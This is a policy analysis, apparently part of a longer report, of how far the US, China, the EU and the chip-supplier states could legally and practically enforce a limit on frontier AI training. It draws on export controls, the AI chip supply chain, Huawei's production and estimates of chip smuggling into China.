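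The Institute for Law & AI concluded that a president could not use existing powers to set up a full system for licensing AI hardware, training and release without Congress. The closest candidate is the Defense Production Act, a Korean War statute that lets the president direct some private production for national defense. In theory, the president could use it to allocate scarce chips only to developers that meet safety conditions. No president has used the allocation power since the end of the Cold War, and according to a more recent analysis in Lawfare, the Act is an unlikely basis for compulsory testing of models, let alone for a ban.

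The FRONTIER Act, a bill before Congress, would change this by letting the Secretary of Commerce suspend the development, release or internal use of a model that presents "an imminent catastrophic risk". It covers developers that train models above 10^26 FLOP. Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026) also describes a bill by Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar to pause advanced development until a federal safety agency exists. That pause would be close to a common limit. The president could veto either bill, and overriding a veto takes two-thirds of both houses.

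A ban on publishing weights would also face a challenge under the First Amendment to the US Constitution, which protects free speech. The digital-rights group EFF fought export controls on encryption software in the 1990s and helped to establish that code is speech. It sees controls on AI models as the same mistake. A public comment led by the Center for Democracy and Technology and Mozilla, which Lawfare discusses, warned that courts might treat export controls on published weights as they treated those on encryption software. Mark and Scher (2025) write in *Governing AI R&D* that the First Amendment probably protects a model's algorithms but not its weights. That distinction seems sensible to me, because programmers read source code to understand one another's ideas and nobody can read a trillion parameters that way, but it is only a prediction, since courts haven't ruled on it.

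They also warn that classifying AI research would be a classic prior restraint, a ban on speech before it takes place, and that requiring licenses for open release would be one too. Courts seldom accept prior restraints. A cap on training compute would probably be easier to defend because it regulates the use of machines.

An international commitment made by treaty also needs the consent of two-thirds of the senators voting, or 67 if all 100 vote. According to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026), Democrats will hold 56 seats in the new Senate, so a treaty with their unanimous support would still need eleven Republicans. A president can instead sign an executive agreement without the Senate's consent, but the next president can usually abandon it, and it wouldn't by itself create the power over training that the government lacks.

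Under current law, the United States counts as one party to a limit on selling frontier models abroad, but as closer to six parties to a limit on training them.

### China

China's government faces fewer legal obstacles. Its Interim Measures for the Management of Generative AI Services, in force since August 2023, require developers to pass a security assessment and register their algorithms before offering the public a service that could sway public opinion. Officials can therefore block the sale of such services in China. The measures exclude research and development that doesn't serve the public in China, so a company could train a very large model for internal use without falling under them.

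China's Ministry of Commerce keeps a catalogue of technologies that need an export license. In 2020 it added algorithms that recommend content to users, which gave Beijing a say over any sale of TikTok's American business. The ministry could restrict model weights the same way. That would be a sharp change, since several of the ten Chinese developers compete by giving their weights away.

Chinese officials also act without published rules. The Wall Street Journal reported in early 2025 that they had told leading AI researchers and entrepreneurs to avoid traveling to the United States. In November 2020, regulators stopped the stock-market listing of Ant Group, the payments company, two days before trading was due to start. A government that can do this could very probably stop ten AI developers. Other governments would find it harder to tell whether it had stopped them, because informal orders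 leave little for outsiders to check.

### The European Union

The EU's leverage over developers comes from the size of its market. The AI Act puts extra duties on developers of models trained with more than 10^25 FLOP, and since August 2026 the European Commission has been able to enforce the Act's rules on general-purpose models. It can demand documents, evaluate a model, order a developer to restrict or withdraw it, and impose fines of up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. These powers apply to American and Chinese developers that sell in Europe as well as to Mistral.

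The EU AI Act does not cover research and development before a model goes on the market. The Commission can keep a dangerous model from European customers, but the Act gives it no general power to stop Mistral from training one.

The EU treaties leave national security to the member states, and the AI Act exempts systems used only for military, defense or national security purposes. An agreement about commercial models could therefore treat the EU as one party, but an agreement that also covered military models would need France's own consent. France may be reluctant to give it. *Legal Challenges to Compute Governance* (Bernabei, Baker and Fabrizio, 2024) quotes the French AI Commission's complaint that President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI would reinforce American dominance by slowing foreign developers.

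### When the government is the holdout

A government may have the power to restrain developers but not want to use it. In a February 2026 dispute, the Pentagon wanted fewer restrictions than Anthropic, which refused to let the military use its models for autonomous weapons or mass surveillance. The Volokh Conspiracy (2026), a legal blog, recounts that Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth threatened to use the Defense Production Act to obtain the technology on the Pentagon's terms. The dispute was about use, not training, but it shows that a state can press a cautious company to do more, in which case the company's own restraint offers little lasting protection.

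A state can also train models itself, or pay a contractor to do so in secret. A law that binds private developers would not cover such a program unless written to do so, so a government that promises to regulate its companies would also have to bind itself.

Policy can also change in less time than it takes to train a frontier model. Biden's 2023 order made developers report on their largest training runs, and Trump rescinded it in 2025. In June 2026 his administration promised voluntary review, shut off Fable ten days later and restored it before the end of the month. *America Needs an Off-Ramp Between Doing Nothing and Shutting AI Down* (Rasser, 2026) blames the lack of any standard process for judging a model's risks or choosing a proportionate remedy. By the end of September attitudes had changed again, and *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) summed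 up the accord's terms as pressing ahead and self-policing. The November elections then gave both houses of Congress to a party that wants more oversight.

An unwilling government counts as only one holdout, but its refusal does more harm than a single company's. If the United States refuses a treaty, all six American developers are free to go on, whereas if one of them refuses a voluntary pledge, the other five may still keep to it.

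### What a willing government can do that companies cannot

Most of the American obstacles are gaps in statute, which Congress can fill. When the executive branch already had the authority, it moved quickly. The chip rules of October 2022 restricted a whole industry's dealings with China at once. A year later, after Chinese buyers began getting around the rules through third countries, Commerce extended the licensing requirements to more destinations. These precedents concern exports, where American presidents have long had wide discretion, so they are weaker evidence that the government could limit what companies do at home.

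Competition law can stop companies from agreeing on a limit among themselves, because it forbids many agreements between rivals to hold back production. Crowell & Moring report that plaintiffs have already sued AI companies over alleged coordination to "pace" development. The government can remove this obstacle under section 708 of the Defense Production Act. The Institute for Law & AI explains that companies carrying out a voluntary agreement with the president's approval gain a defense against antitrust suits, and that such an agreement could include a pause or a set pace for larger training runs.

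Even with that protection, an agreement covers only the companies that sign it, whereas a statute with a threshold of 10^26 FLOP would also bind Thinking Machines and any later entrant that trained a model with that much compute.

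## Which states control the supply of AI chips

Whether supplier states can keep a newcomer from training a frontier model depends on how hard their firms are to replace. Making an AI chip involves several industries in different parts of the world. *Artificial Intelligence as an Economic, Environmental, Geopolitical, and Social Transformation* (2026) cites an OECD finding that chip production can require more than a thousand process steps and, for some circuits, as many as 500 specialized chemicals. Most inputs have many suppliers, but a few have only one, two or three.

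### From the design to the finished chip

Nvidia designs most of the world's AI chips, though estimates of its lead vary. *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a paper on chokepoints in the AI supply chain, reports that one firm, evidently Nvidia, has about 86% of the market. Stanford HAI attributes just over 60% of the world's AI compute to Nvidia. The lower figure probably includes more of the chips that Google and Amazon design for their own data centers. The difference hardly matters for a count by government, because all three companies are American. MacroPolo's *AI Chips Supply Chain Map* puts the American share of design and design software combined at 85% and China's at 5%.

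Chip design software is harder to replace than the designs. Engineers lay out billions of transistors with programs from Synopsys and Cadence, both American, or from Siemens EDA, which is based in Oregon and has a German parent. In May 2025 the US Commerce Department ordered all three to stop selling to China. It lifted the order about five weeks later as part of a trade deal.

**Lithography.** A factory, or fab, uses light to print the design onto a silicon wafer. The finest patterns require extreme ultraviolet (EUV) lithography machines, which only ASML of the Netherlands makes. The machines took decades and billions of dollars to develop, according to Sastry and colleagues. ASML in turn depends on two German companies, Zeiss for the mirrors and Trumpf for the laser that drives the light source. ASML's subsidiary Cymer builds the light source in San Diego.

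Older machines use deep ultraviolet (DUV) light. The best of these, immersion machines, put a film of water between the lens and the wafer to sharpen the image. ASML and Japan's Nikon make them. A fab can use them to print quite advanced chips by exposing each wafer several times, but this costs more and produces more defective chips. China's leading lithography company is far behind. According to CSET, a research center at Georgetown University, it has reached only 4% of the market for a still older type of machine that prints legacy chips.

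Deposition machines lay down thin films of material, etching machines cut patterns into them, and inspection machines detect defects. The main suppliers are Applied Materials, Lam Research and KLA in the United States and Tokyo Electron in Japan. *Artificial Intelligence* estimates that five firms, presumably these four and ASML, sell about 70% of all wafer-fabrication equipment.

Chinese companies are catching up fastest here. CSET found that their share of the deposition market rose from 2% to 7% between 2019 and 2024. According to ChinaTalk's *Will the MATCH Act Change Chip Controls?*, Chinese etching and deposition tools are at or near the level that advanced chips require, but they may be slower, and China would struggle to build enough of them. According to TrendForce's *China Semicon Equipment*, the main obstacle is the lack of close feedback between Chinese toolmakers and leading-edge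 fabs, which makes reliable output hard to achieve.

Japan's strongest position is in chipmaking materials. Shin-Etsu and SUMCO are major producers of silicon wafers, and Shin-Etsu, JSR and Tokyo Ohka Kogyo are important suppliers of photoresist, the light-sensitive coating that takes the printed pattern. In July 2019, during a dispute over wartime labor, Japan tightened licensing for three chip materials sold to South Korea. South Korean fabs kept running. Local firms replaced much of the hydrogen fluoride, a cleaning and etching chemical, within about a year, and chipmakers bought some photoresist from a JSR joint venture in Belgium. Japan kept granting licenses, so this was a much milder test than an embargo. It suggests that some materials can be replaced within months, but that the most specialized ones still came from a Japanese company.

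**Fabrication.** TSMC of Taiwan makes almost every leading AI chip. Its share is usually put at about 90%, as in the UN Scientific Advisory Board's *Verification of Frontier AI*, but that figure may rest on old data. Sastry and colleagues trace their version to 2020, when it covered only contract manufacturing of fairly advanced chips and Samsung had the other 10%. The 92% that *Artificial Intelligence* gives for Taiwan comes from a 2021 study. TSMC clearly leads, but the exact percentage is unreliable.

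TSMC announced its first advanced American fab in May 2020, and Stanford HAI dates the start of its US operations to 2025. So even the company that already knew how to do this step took around five years to reproduce part of it abroad.

AI chips need stacks of very fast memory, called high-bandwidth memory (HBM), beside the processor. SK Hynix and Samsung in South Korea and Micron in the United States make nearly all of it. *Artificial Intelligence* gives SK Hynix a 57% market share and measures HBM's concentration at 4,174, the sum of the squares of the firms' percentage shares. These figures imply shares of 22% and 21% for the other two firms, so the South Korean firms together supply nearly four-fifths of HBM.

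Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Components Explorer* (2026) found that four American chip designers took nearly the whole supply of memory for AI chips in the second half of 2025. All three manufacturers were effectively sold out, and Epoch AI expects the shortage to last through 2027. Customers have reportedly offered to pay for new production lines at SK Hynix, which suggests that funding alone isn't enough to increase production quickly.

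The last step, packaging, joins processor and memory on a thin layer of silicon wiring. TSMC does about 90% of this work. Packaging was the main bottleneck for AI chips in late 2024 and early 2025, according to Epoch AI, but TSMC expanded during 2025 and the shortage eased. Packaging capacity evidently grows faster than memory capacity, at least for a company with the know-how.

The replacement times below are rough judgments from these cases, for a rich country that lacks the step today.

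| Step | Main firms | Share | Time to replace | Who holds a veto |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chip design | Nvidia, Google, Amazon, AMD (US) | Nvidia 60–86% | 2–4 years | Nobody |
| Design software | Synopsys, Cadence (US); Siemens EDA (US, German parent) | With design, 85% American | 5 years or more | United States |
| EUV lithography | ASML (Netherlands), with Zeiss and Trumpf (Germany) | 100% | 10 years or more | Netherlands, Germany |
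| Immersion DUV lithography | ASML (Netherlands), Nikon (Japan) | Nearly all | 5 years or more | Netherlands and Japan jointly |
| Deposition, etching, inspection | Applied Materials, Lam, KLA (US); Tokyo Electron (Japan) | With ASML, about 70% of all tools | 3–10 years | United States and Japan jointly |
| Materials | Shin-Etsu, SUMCO, JSR, Tokyo Ohka Kogyo (Japan) | Five firms make 90% of wafers | Months to several years | Japan, for the most specialized |
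| Fabrication | TSMC (Taiwan) | About 90% | 5 years or more | Taiwan |
| HBM | SK Hynix, Samsung (South Korea); Micron (US) | 79% and 21% | 3 years or more | South Korea |
| Packaging | TSMC (Taiwan) | About 90% | 1–3 years | Nobody for long |

### Which states hold a veto

A state has a veto over AI chips if nobody can make them in large numbers without its firms and replacing those firms would take more than about three years. The states usually listed as suppliers are the United States, the Netherlands, Taiwan and Japan. All four pass this test, though Japan's case is the least clear because its strength is spread over many materials and tools, some of which are replaceable.

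South Korea should also be on the list. Belfield includes it, and MacroPolo also counts five countries in the critical path. If SK Hynix and Samsung stopped selling HBM, the whole world would depend on Micron, which makes about a fifth of today's output. Samsung is also TSMC's nearest competitor in fabrication, so a customer that TSMC turned away would probably go there next. On this evidence, South Korea belongs on the list more than Japan does.

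ASML can't build an EUV machine without Zeiss's mirrors, so Germany could block production by withholding them. But it has little occasion to act separately from the Netherlands. Most dual-use goods move freely within the EU, so Zeiss doesn't normally need an export license to ship to ASML, and the Dutch government licenses the finished machine. A country that bought German mirrors but no Dutch machine would still have to develop most of the machine itself. Germany's cooperation would matter more if the Netherlands wanted to sell the machines and other governments wanted to stop it.

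Dividing the supply chain more finely adds states to the list. ETO's *Beyond TSMC and EUV* reports that the Austrian firm EV Group makes 83% of the tools that bond and align wafers, and that Japan has 88% of the market for wafer handlers. It adds that wafer handlers are relatively simple and that five other countries, including China, already produce some. A large market share gives a government much less power when other countries could expand production within a year or two.

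A newcomer needs every step of the chip supply chain, so a refusal at one indispensable step can be enough to deny it chips. The six states with a veto don't all have to agree. Suppose a wealthy state with no chip industry wants the 145,000 H100s of the reference run. The US government can stop Nvidia from selling them. If the state then commissions a chip of its own design, it needs memory that only South Korean and American firms make, and those two governments can stop it together.

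How quickly a ban works also depends on which step of the supply chain it targets. A ban on finished chips takes effect with the next shipment, while a ban on EUV machines stops new fabs but doesn't affect chips from fabs that already have the machines. So although the Netherlands has the most complete monopoly in the chain, a Dutch ban would be one of the slowest to reduce the supply of chips.

Taiwan is a special case in a count of governments because China claims it and most states, including the United States, don't formally recognize it as a country. Its government can license TSMC's exports as other governments license theirs, but it probably couldn't sign a treaty alongside China. If China took control of the island, it would gain jurisdiction over the world's most important fabs, though they would keep producing chips only if they survived the takeover and their foreign suppliers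 continued to support them.

### How the foreign direct product rule extends American power

The foreign direct product rule extends American export controls to some goods that have never been in the United States. A chip manufacturer in Taiwan, for example, needs a license from the Commerce Department if a chip meets two conditions. First, the chip must be the direct product of specified American technology or software, or come from a plant whose essential equipment is such a product. Second, it must be going to a country or buyer that the rule covers.

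Practically every advanced fab uses American tools, so nearly every advanced chip meets the first test. The US government can then decide which buyers to bring under the second test.

In May 2020 Commerce extended the rule to chips designed by Huawei, the Chinese telecommunications company that was then TSMC's second-largest customer after Apple. TSMC took no new orders from Huawei and stopped shipping to it in mid-September. Commerce applied the rule to advanced AI chips for buyers anywhere in China in October 2022, and to HBM in December 2024. Epoch AI found that the HBM controls effectively closed the Chinese market to the memory makers, although Samsung, which had reason to sell as much as it could before the expected ban, shipped an estimated 7 million HBM stacks to Chinese customers that month.

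The same legal argument applies to ASML. ChinaTalk explains that ASML's and Tokyo Electron's machines all rely on some American technology, and that Washington could punish disobedience by cutting off the companies' access to it, fining them or seizing assets. But American officials have so far preferred to negotiate. When they extended the rule to more chipmaking tools in December 2024, they exempted exports from the Netherlands and Japan, whose governments run their own export controls.

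In June 1982 President Reagan tried to stop European companies from using American technology in equipment for a Soviet gas pipeline. Britain and France ordered their companies to deliver anyway, and Reagan withdrew the measure that November. The EU could give ASML a similar order, but ASML would risk losing Cymer's light sources, so it has much more to fear than the pipeline companies had.

Companies can also design American technology out of their products. A report republished by The Republic of Agora (2024) warned that China was turning to suppliers in Japan, the Netherlands, Taiwan, Israel and South Korea and looking for approaches not modeled on American technology. Each use of the rule gives foreign toolmakers another reason to avoid American parts, although replacing a light source or an inspection tool would take years.

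The number of states controlling supply is close to one for finished chips, because TSMC and the memory makers have obeyed the US government. It is still three for chipmaking machines, parts and servicing, because the Dutch and Japanese governments make their own decisions and nobody has tested whether the United States can overrule them.

A count of one has a serious weakness, though, because the rule can't be used against the United States itself. If the United States were the holdout, Taiwan, South Korea, Japan and the Netherlands would have to withhold chips and machines from the country most of them depend on for defense. American developers would also keep the roughly three-quarters of the world's AI compute already in the country. Supplier controls therefore let the United States enforce a limit on others but offer other governments little protection if it declines to join.

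### Allied controls on chipmaking tools, 2019–2026

The Netherlands made the first important decision in 2019, when its government, under heavy American pressure, blocked ASML's first sale of an EUV machine to China at the last minute (IO+, *ASML caught between US and China over MATCH Act*, 2026). No government had to apply its law in another's territory. China still has no EUV machine from ASML, and Chinese chipmakers switched to DUV machines, which remained legal.

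In October 2022 the United States restricted sales of advanced chips and chipmaking tools to China without waiting for its allies. American toolmakers lost business that Dutch and Japanese competitors could still take. The three governments reached an understanding in January 2023. Japan's controls on 23 types of equipment took effect that July, and the Netherlands began requiring licenses for the more advanced immersion machines in September. The allied rules were narrower than the American ones and came nine to eleven months later.

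The remaining gap gave China time to buy chipmaking equipment. Tom's Hardware's *U.S. lawmakers ask top fab tool makers about their sales to China* reported in late 2024 that China was buying more of it than the United States, South Korea and Taiwan combined. IO+ puts China's spending on DUV machines, the type used to make Huawei's AI chips, at more than $13 billion between 2024 and early 2026, and says more than 300 are now thought to be running there.

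Servicing has become the most contentious issue. Lithography and etching tools need constant calibration and new parts, so ASML and Tokyo Electron keep full-time staff at their customers' fabs. The United States forbids American toolmakers to service equipment in China's advanced fabs. The Netherlands and Japan let their companies do so, even for machines those companies can no longer sell there.

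The Multilateral Alignment of Technology Controls on Hardware (MATCH) Act, a bill introduced in both houses of Congress in April 2026, would close that gap. According to Tom's Hardware's *Congress moves to strip the DoC of chip-export discretion*, it would ban exports of immersion DUV machines to anywhere in China. It would also name five Chinese companies, including Huawei and the chipmaker SMIC, and require a license to supply their plants with tools, parts or servicing. Commerce would normally refuse that license. Allies would have 150 days to adopt equivalent controls. If they didn't, Commerce would apply the foreign direct product rule to their companies' machines.

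The Senate version allows an extension of up to 90 days (Zhang, 2026, *Netherlands Seeks To Block US Bill Restricting China’s Access To Chipmaking Tools*). If the bill became law at the end of December, the deadline would fall at the end of May 2027, or in late August with the full extension. The bill's sponsors expect it to pass as part of the annual defense bill.

The Dutch government is openly trying to stop the MATCH Act, a US bill to curb ASML's exports. In November its foreign ministry told Politico that such extraterritorial measures were "unacceptable between partners". *Netherlands calls US bid to curb ASML exports unacceptable* (Stanciuc, 2026) also reported the statement. A week later Foreign Minister Tom Berendsen said during a visit to Beijing that the focus was on making sure the bill didn't pass. *Dutch parliament sends letter urging US Congress to rethink MATCH Act* (The Hague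 Insider, 2026) reports that the parliament wrote to Congress at the start of December and that Prime Minister Rob Jetten was seeking European support.

Money is part of the reason. ASML expects about 20% of its 2026 sales to come from China, down from 29.1% in 2025, and IO+ estimates that up to $9 billion in sales is at risk. Under Chinese decrees adopted this year, foreign companies can also face heavy penalties for breaking contracts to comply with another country's sanctions, so ASML might be unable to obey one country's law without breaking another's.

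The governments also disagree about whom they are defending themselves against. Freedom Bunker's *America’s China Chip Crackdown Pits US Security Hawks Against Dutch Tech Giant* (2026) quotes the Center for European Policy Analysis, a Washington think tank, as saying that Europe's main security problem is Russia, not China. Germany has objected to the bill too. The Dutch politician Bart Groothuis complains of a double standard, since Washington wants to block sales of European machines to China while letting American companies sell AI chips there. Nvidia got permission to sell them in return for giving the US government a quarter of the proceeds. The complaint seems fair, because a finished chip helps a Chinese developer sooner than a machine for making chips does.

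Japan would face the same deadline for Tokyo Electron's and Nikon's machines. The argument about Russia matters less in Japan, which has China as a neighbor, but Tokyo Electron earned about two-fifths of its revenue in China in the year to March 2025. South Korea is less directly affected, because the bill's negotiations are mainly about Dutch and Japanese tools. But Washington already has other leverage over South Korea, because Samsung and SK Hynix run large memory fabs in China. In 2025 Commerce ended the companies' standing permission to equip those fabs with American tools and required them to renew licenses every year instead.

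It is unclear how much a servicing ban would achieve. ChinaTalk reports that some experts expect the affected tools to fail within a year, but calls this doubtful because ASML and Tokyo Electron employ Chinese engineers who could go on repairing the machines for another employer. Spare parts are a harder problem. The lasers in DUV machines come from Cymer or Gigaphoton of Japan, and the bill does not make clear whether those firms could keep delivering them, though a Beijing company might replace those firms as a supplier.

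### Whether a small number of suppliers makes agreement easier

Belfield's comparison with the less concentrated trade in nuclear equipment is a good argument that governments could monitor chip production. Koopmanschap and Barten draw the same conclusion in *How to Catch a GPU* (2026). They think the few existing fabs, packaging plants and memory makers could be tracked, and in the worst case shut down. But they assess only technical feasibility, explicitly leaving out the legal and commercial obstacles and sovereignty disputes that have caused most of the trouble since 2019.

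Market concentration doesn't ensure agreement among governments and can make it harder. When dozens of firms sell a product, each loses little by giving up one customer, but ASML and its government would bear most of the cost of a lithography ban themselves. The 48 governments in the Nuclear Suppliers Group follow common guidelines for the nuclear trade, while the five or six states that supply chips haven't managed to agree on who may repair a machine.

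The Coordinating Committee for Multilateral Export Controls (CoCom) is a precedent for close cooperation. From 1950 to 1994 it kept common lists of technology that its members would not freely sell to the Soviet bloc. By the end it had 17 members, including the United States, Japan and most of NATO. CoCom worked by consensus, without a treaty, and left enforcement to each government.

Even then a single sale could do lasting damage. Between 1982 and 1984 the Japanese company Toshiba Machine shipped advanced milling machines for ship propellers to a Leningrad shipyard, with controllers from the Norwegian state arms maker Kongsberg. It had told Japanese officials they were simpler models. American officials believed the machines helped the Soviet navy build quieter submarines. After the affair became public in 1987, Japan tightened its enforcement, and Congress barred Toshiba Machine and Kongsberg's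 trading arm from the American market for three years. Japan and Norway had both agreed to the controls but did not adequately check what their own companies sold, and any agreement among chip suppliers would face the same problem.

CoCom's members also had a common adversary. Belfield similarly attributes today's cooperation to shared concern about China and to the supplier states' alliances with the United States. If China joined a common limit on frontier AI, the supplier states would be withholding chips mainly from third countries. That would cost ASML and Tokyo Electron much less than losing their Chinese customers, but the supplier states could no longer justify the controls as a defense against China. They would need to be worried about frontier AI itself, wherever someone trains it, and to believe that the United States was holding its own developers to the same limit.

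## Chips outside the suppliers' control

If China refused to join a limit, the supplier states might still try to keep its developers below the limit. Their success would depend on the chips China can use without their help: those it makes, those smugglers bring in, and those already in its data centers. The United States has restricted China's supply since October 2022, so there are four years of evidence.

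### Chips that China makes

Huawei designs the leading Chinese AI chips, the Ascend series, and SMIC increasingly makes their processors. Epoch AI estimates that Huawei will produce about 1.5 million Ascends in 2026, while Nvidia will produce 5.9 million chips. The Ascends are also much slower than Nvidia's chips. The newest, the Ascend 950, has about half the speed of an H100 in 8-bit arithmetic. Huawei's projected output is equivalent to 880,000 H100s, less than 4% of Nvidia's 23 million.

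That ratio helps compare the two companies, but a limit on AI depends on how many large training runs the chips would support. Huawei's output for this one year would be enough for six reference runs (each 145,000 H100s for 100 days).

But much of it depends on foreign parts. The Ascend 910C, Huawei's best chip of 2025, contained processors from TSMC and HBM from South Korea, according to a teardown. Chinese firms bought more than 10 million stacks of foreign HBM before the American controls of December 2024, and Epoch AI expects that stockpile to run out in 2026. About 430,000 of this year's Ascends use stockpiled HBM or HBM smuggled in last year, and another 80,000 use newly smuggled HBM. Only 240,000 use HBM from the Chinese makers, CXMT and the smaller XMC. The remaining 750,000 use slower, cheaper memory that CXMT already makes in volume.

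The chips with Chinese HBM amount to some 120,000 H100-equivalents, slightly too few for one reference run in 100 days. Those with slower memory add perhaps 380,000. Huawei designed these slower-memory chips to process users' prompts, which is one stage of running a finished model. But their ratio of memory bandwidth to computing speed is about the same as an H100's, so developers might be able to train models on them.

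HBM is difficult to make because each stack joins several memory chips vertically, and one bad chip or joint can ruin the whole stack. Processors are less of a constraint. SemiAnalysis' *Huawei Ascend Production Ramp* calculates that 20,000 wafers a month would yield millions of Ascend processors, and that SMIC can make about 60,000 advanced wafers a month in 2026. CXMT devoted only 5,000 wafers a month to HBM at the end of 2025. Epoch AI's model projects 100,000 a month in 2028.

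Huawei would then produce just under a million H100-equivalents a year using only Chinese HBM. Nvidia would produce close to 100 million, so Huawei's share would fall to about 1%. Yet a million is roughly eight times what Chinese HBM supports today and enough for nearly seven reference runs. In Epoch AI's optimistic case for 2030, Huawei makes 12 to 18 million.

Lithography limits the speed of each chip. SMIC has no EUV machines and has to use DUV instead. Epoch AI expects this to keep SMIC at 5-to-7-nanometer-class chips until at least the end of the decade, with about half as many transistors per square millimeter as TSMC's. Huawei plans to compensate by stacking two processor layers, a technique it calls LogicFolding, but the first Ascend to use it is not due until 2030. Most of the tools it needs to bond the layers, including those of EV Group in Austria, are outside export controls.

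A frontier run on Chinese-designed chips already looks possible in theory. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* describes a Huawei data center in Inner Mongolia with older Ascend chips equivalent to about 81,000 H100s. The data center would need about 180 days for the reference run at 40% utilization, or 240 days at 30%, by the chips-and-days formula. Both are within the nine-month limit on worthwhile runs.

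Software may push utilization lower than that. DeepSeek couldn't complete a training run for its R2 model on Ascends, even with help from Huawei engineers, and went back to Nvidia. It reportedly did some of the training for V4, released in preview in April 2026, on Ascends. Cunningham's *The DeepSeek Leak and China's AI Hardware Claims* points out that "training" covers several stages and that Huawei didn't specify which one used its chips. Epoch AI's *Why China isn't about to leap ahead of the West on compute* concludes that Chinese developers will prefer Western chips for at least the next few years but can train on Chinese ones at a higher cost. A government determined to exceed a limit would probably accept that cost.

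### Whether controls speed up self-sufficiency

Jensen Huang, who ran Nvidia until November 2026, argued that the restrictions were fueling the rise of Chinese competitors, according to The Korea Times' *How China gets the Nvidia chips it needs to develop AI*. The Vanguard USA's *Langdao Silex claims a 15W EUV source, far below ASML's* reports a similar argument from ASML's finance chief, that the MATCH Act would push China to build its own tools. Both companies want to sell to China, but the argument is plausible. Developers who can't get Nvidia chips use Huawei's Ascend chips, find faults in the software and help fix them, which makes the next Ascend easier to use.

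China's chipmaking shows some signs of accelerating. Huawei announced in September that its next AI chip would be ready in the first quarter of 2027, three quarters ahead of schedule. *China's first home-grown immersion DUV production reveals real test beyond prototypes* (Li, 2026) reports that China has begun producing its own immersion DUV machines. *Chinese chipmaking tool roadmaps examined* (James, 2026) puts production at only five machines a year, compared with ASML's 130.

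EUV is much further off. Richard Yu, a senior Huawei executive, confirmed in October that China was developing its own machine but gave no date, according to *Китай разрабатывает передовой EUV-литограф* (2026). James mentions a prototype that has not yet produced a chip. Also in October, the startup Langdao Silex exhibited an EUV light source without switching it on. It claimed an output of more than 15 watts, compared with about 250 watts for the sources ASML introduced for commercial production in 2018 and 2019. Tom's Hardware's *China startup demoes prototype EUV light source* says that Langdao needs another three to five years to bring its source to market, and a scanner also needs mirrors, stages and other parts. Jo (2026), in *China talks up EUV progress, but gap with ASML remains wide*, is similarly cautious.

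China's drive for self-sufficiency is also older than the chip controls. Kwang and Lee, in *Can China's chip ambitions reshape the global tech landscape?*, trace it to the Made in China 2025 plan, which Beijing published in 2015. The controls have probably increased the urgency and given Huawei customers who would rather have bought from Nvidia. But in both accounts China eventually makes AI chips in large numbers. The accounts differ on the year, which matters a great deal for trade policy but less for deciding whether China's consent is necessary.

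### Smuggled chips

Selling controlled chips is legal inside China, so stopping smugglers is mostly up to the exporting and transit countries. Nobody has a record of the total number of smuggled chips. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates it twice, once from chips that leave the legal supply chain and once from chips on sale in China.

To estimate diversion, Epoch AI added up the cases from 2024 and 2025 that it found in indictments and press investigations, which came to nearly 300,000 H100-equivalents. It reduced the total to allow for false allegations and for chips that may never have reached China, then raised it to allow for undetected smuggling. The upward adjustment assumes that about a quarter of diversion is detected, a guess based partly on detection rates for tax evasion and corporate fraud. The median estimate is 530,000 H100-equivalents.

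For the resale estimate, Epoch AI multiplied the number of dealers in China's gray market by the number of chips each might sell in a year. Reporters had found roughly 70 to 100 dealers in 2024, but a dealer's annual sales could range from about 200 to 12,000 chips. The median estimate, which allows for buyers who bypass dealers, is 700,000 chips.

Combining the two estimates gives a median of 660,000 H100-equivalents smuggled through 2025, about a third of China's compute, with a 90% range of 290,000 to 1.6 million. This range is narrower than either estimate's own range, which would be justified if their errors were independent. But several cases appear in both sets of evidence, so the real uncertainty is probably wider.

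Other evidence points to a similar scale. ChinaTalk, building on earlier work by the Center for a New American Security, estimated 452,000. Such estimates are fragile. ChinaTalk's figure for 2025 alone rose from 240,000 to 312,000 when one large case became public. Epoch AI found that, in customs data for 2024 and 2025, China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports to China. At the prices in Epoch AI's list of cases, the difference would buy about 140,000 to 180,000 H100-equivalents.

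The median of 660,000 is 4.6 times 145,000, so the smuggled stock alone would support more than four reference runs at once. Even the low estimate would support two. But the chips are scattered among many buyers, some of whom ordered only a few hundred at a time, and Nvidia doesn't service them. A company would have trouble assembling enough for one run, but the Chinese government could requisition them.

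In the largest case, US prosecutors accuse employees of the server maker Supermicro of diverting $2.5 billion worth of equipment, which Epoch AI converts to about 141,000 H100-equivalents, or almost exactly one reference run. The case is unproven, and the indictment states only that $510 million worth reached China. If the larger figure is right, a single scheme moved nearly enough chips to train a frontier model, which should also worry anyone who hopes to deny chips to smaller states.

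### Licensed chips that Beijing doesn't want

The United States now also lets China buy some of the chips it once withheld. In December 2025 President Trump said that approved Chinese customers could buy Nvidia's H200, which matches the H100 in arithmetic speed and has more memory. Financial Express' *Has Nvidia stopped US-approved H200 shipments to China* reports that under the rule that followed in January, the Commerce Department would consider applications case by case instead of presuming refusal, and shipments to China could not exceed half the number sold to American customers for domestic use. The Information's *U.S. Commerce Department Rushed to Clear Nvidia H200 Exports to China* reports that the official in charge of export controls pressed his staff to approve sales faster.

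The Council on Foreign Relations' *China's AI Chip Deficit* warned that three million H200s in 2026 would give China more computing power than it could make for itself until 2028 or 2029. Far fewer got in because Beijing held them back. In August, it began admitting H200s under its own import licenses. *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses* (James, 2026) reports that each company's allowance could be as many as 100,000 chips, but most of them had to stay outside the mainland.

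In November about 600,000 H200s were in Hong Kong, and several large internet companies had received only about 10,000 each, according to CNA's *Nvidia chips pile up in Hong Kong as China withholds import approval*. The price of an H200 server on the mainland's unofficial market had roughly tripled in a year, so the companies wanted more. Beijing apparently prefers a shortage now to dependence on American chips later. This counts against Huang's argument, since the offer of good American chips didn't persuade China to give up on domestic ones.

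On November 17 Nvidia announced that it had stopped shipping licensed H200-generation chips to China, after sales of $2.4 billion in the previous quarter. The Straits Times' *Nvidia stops selling AI chips to China despite US approval* reports that the company gave no reason. The 600,000 chips in Hong Kong are enough for four reference runs. They are already on Chinese territory, and Beijing could let them into the mainland at any time.

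Restraining China by denial would also require a consistent American policy through several presidencies.

### Chips already installed

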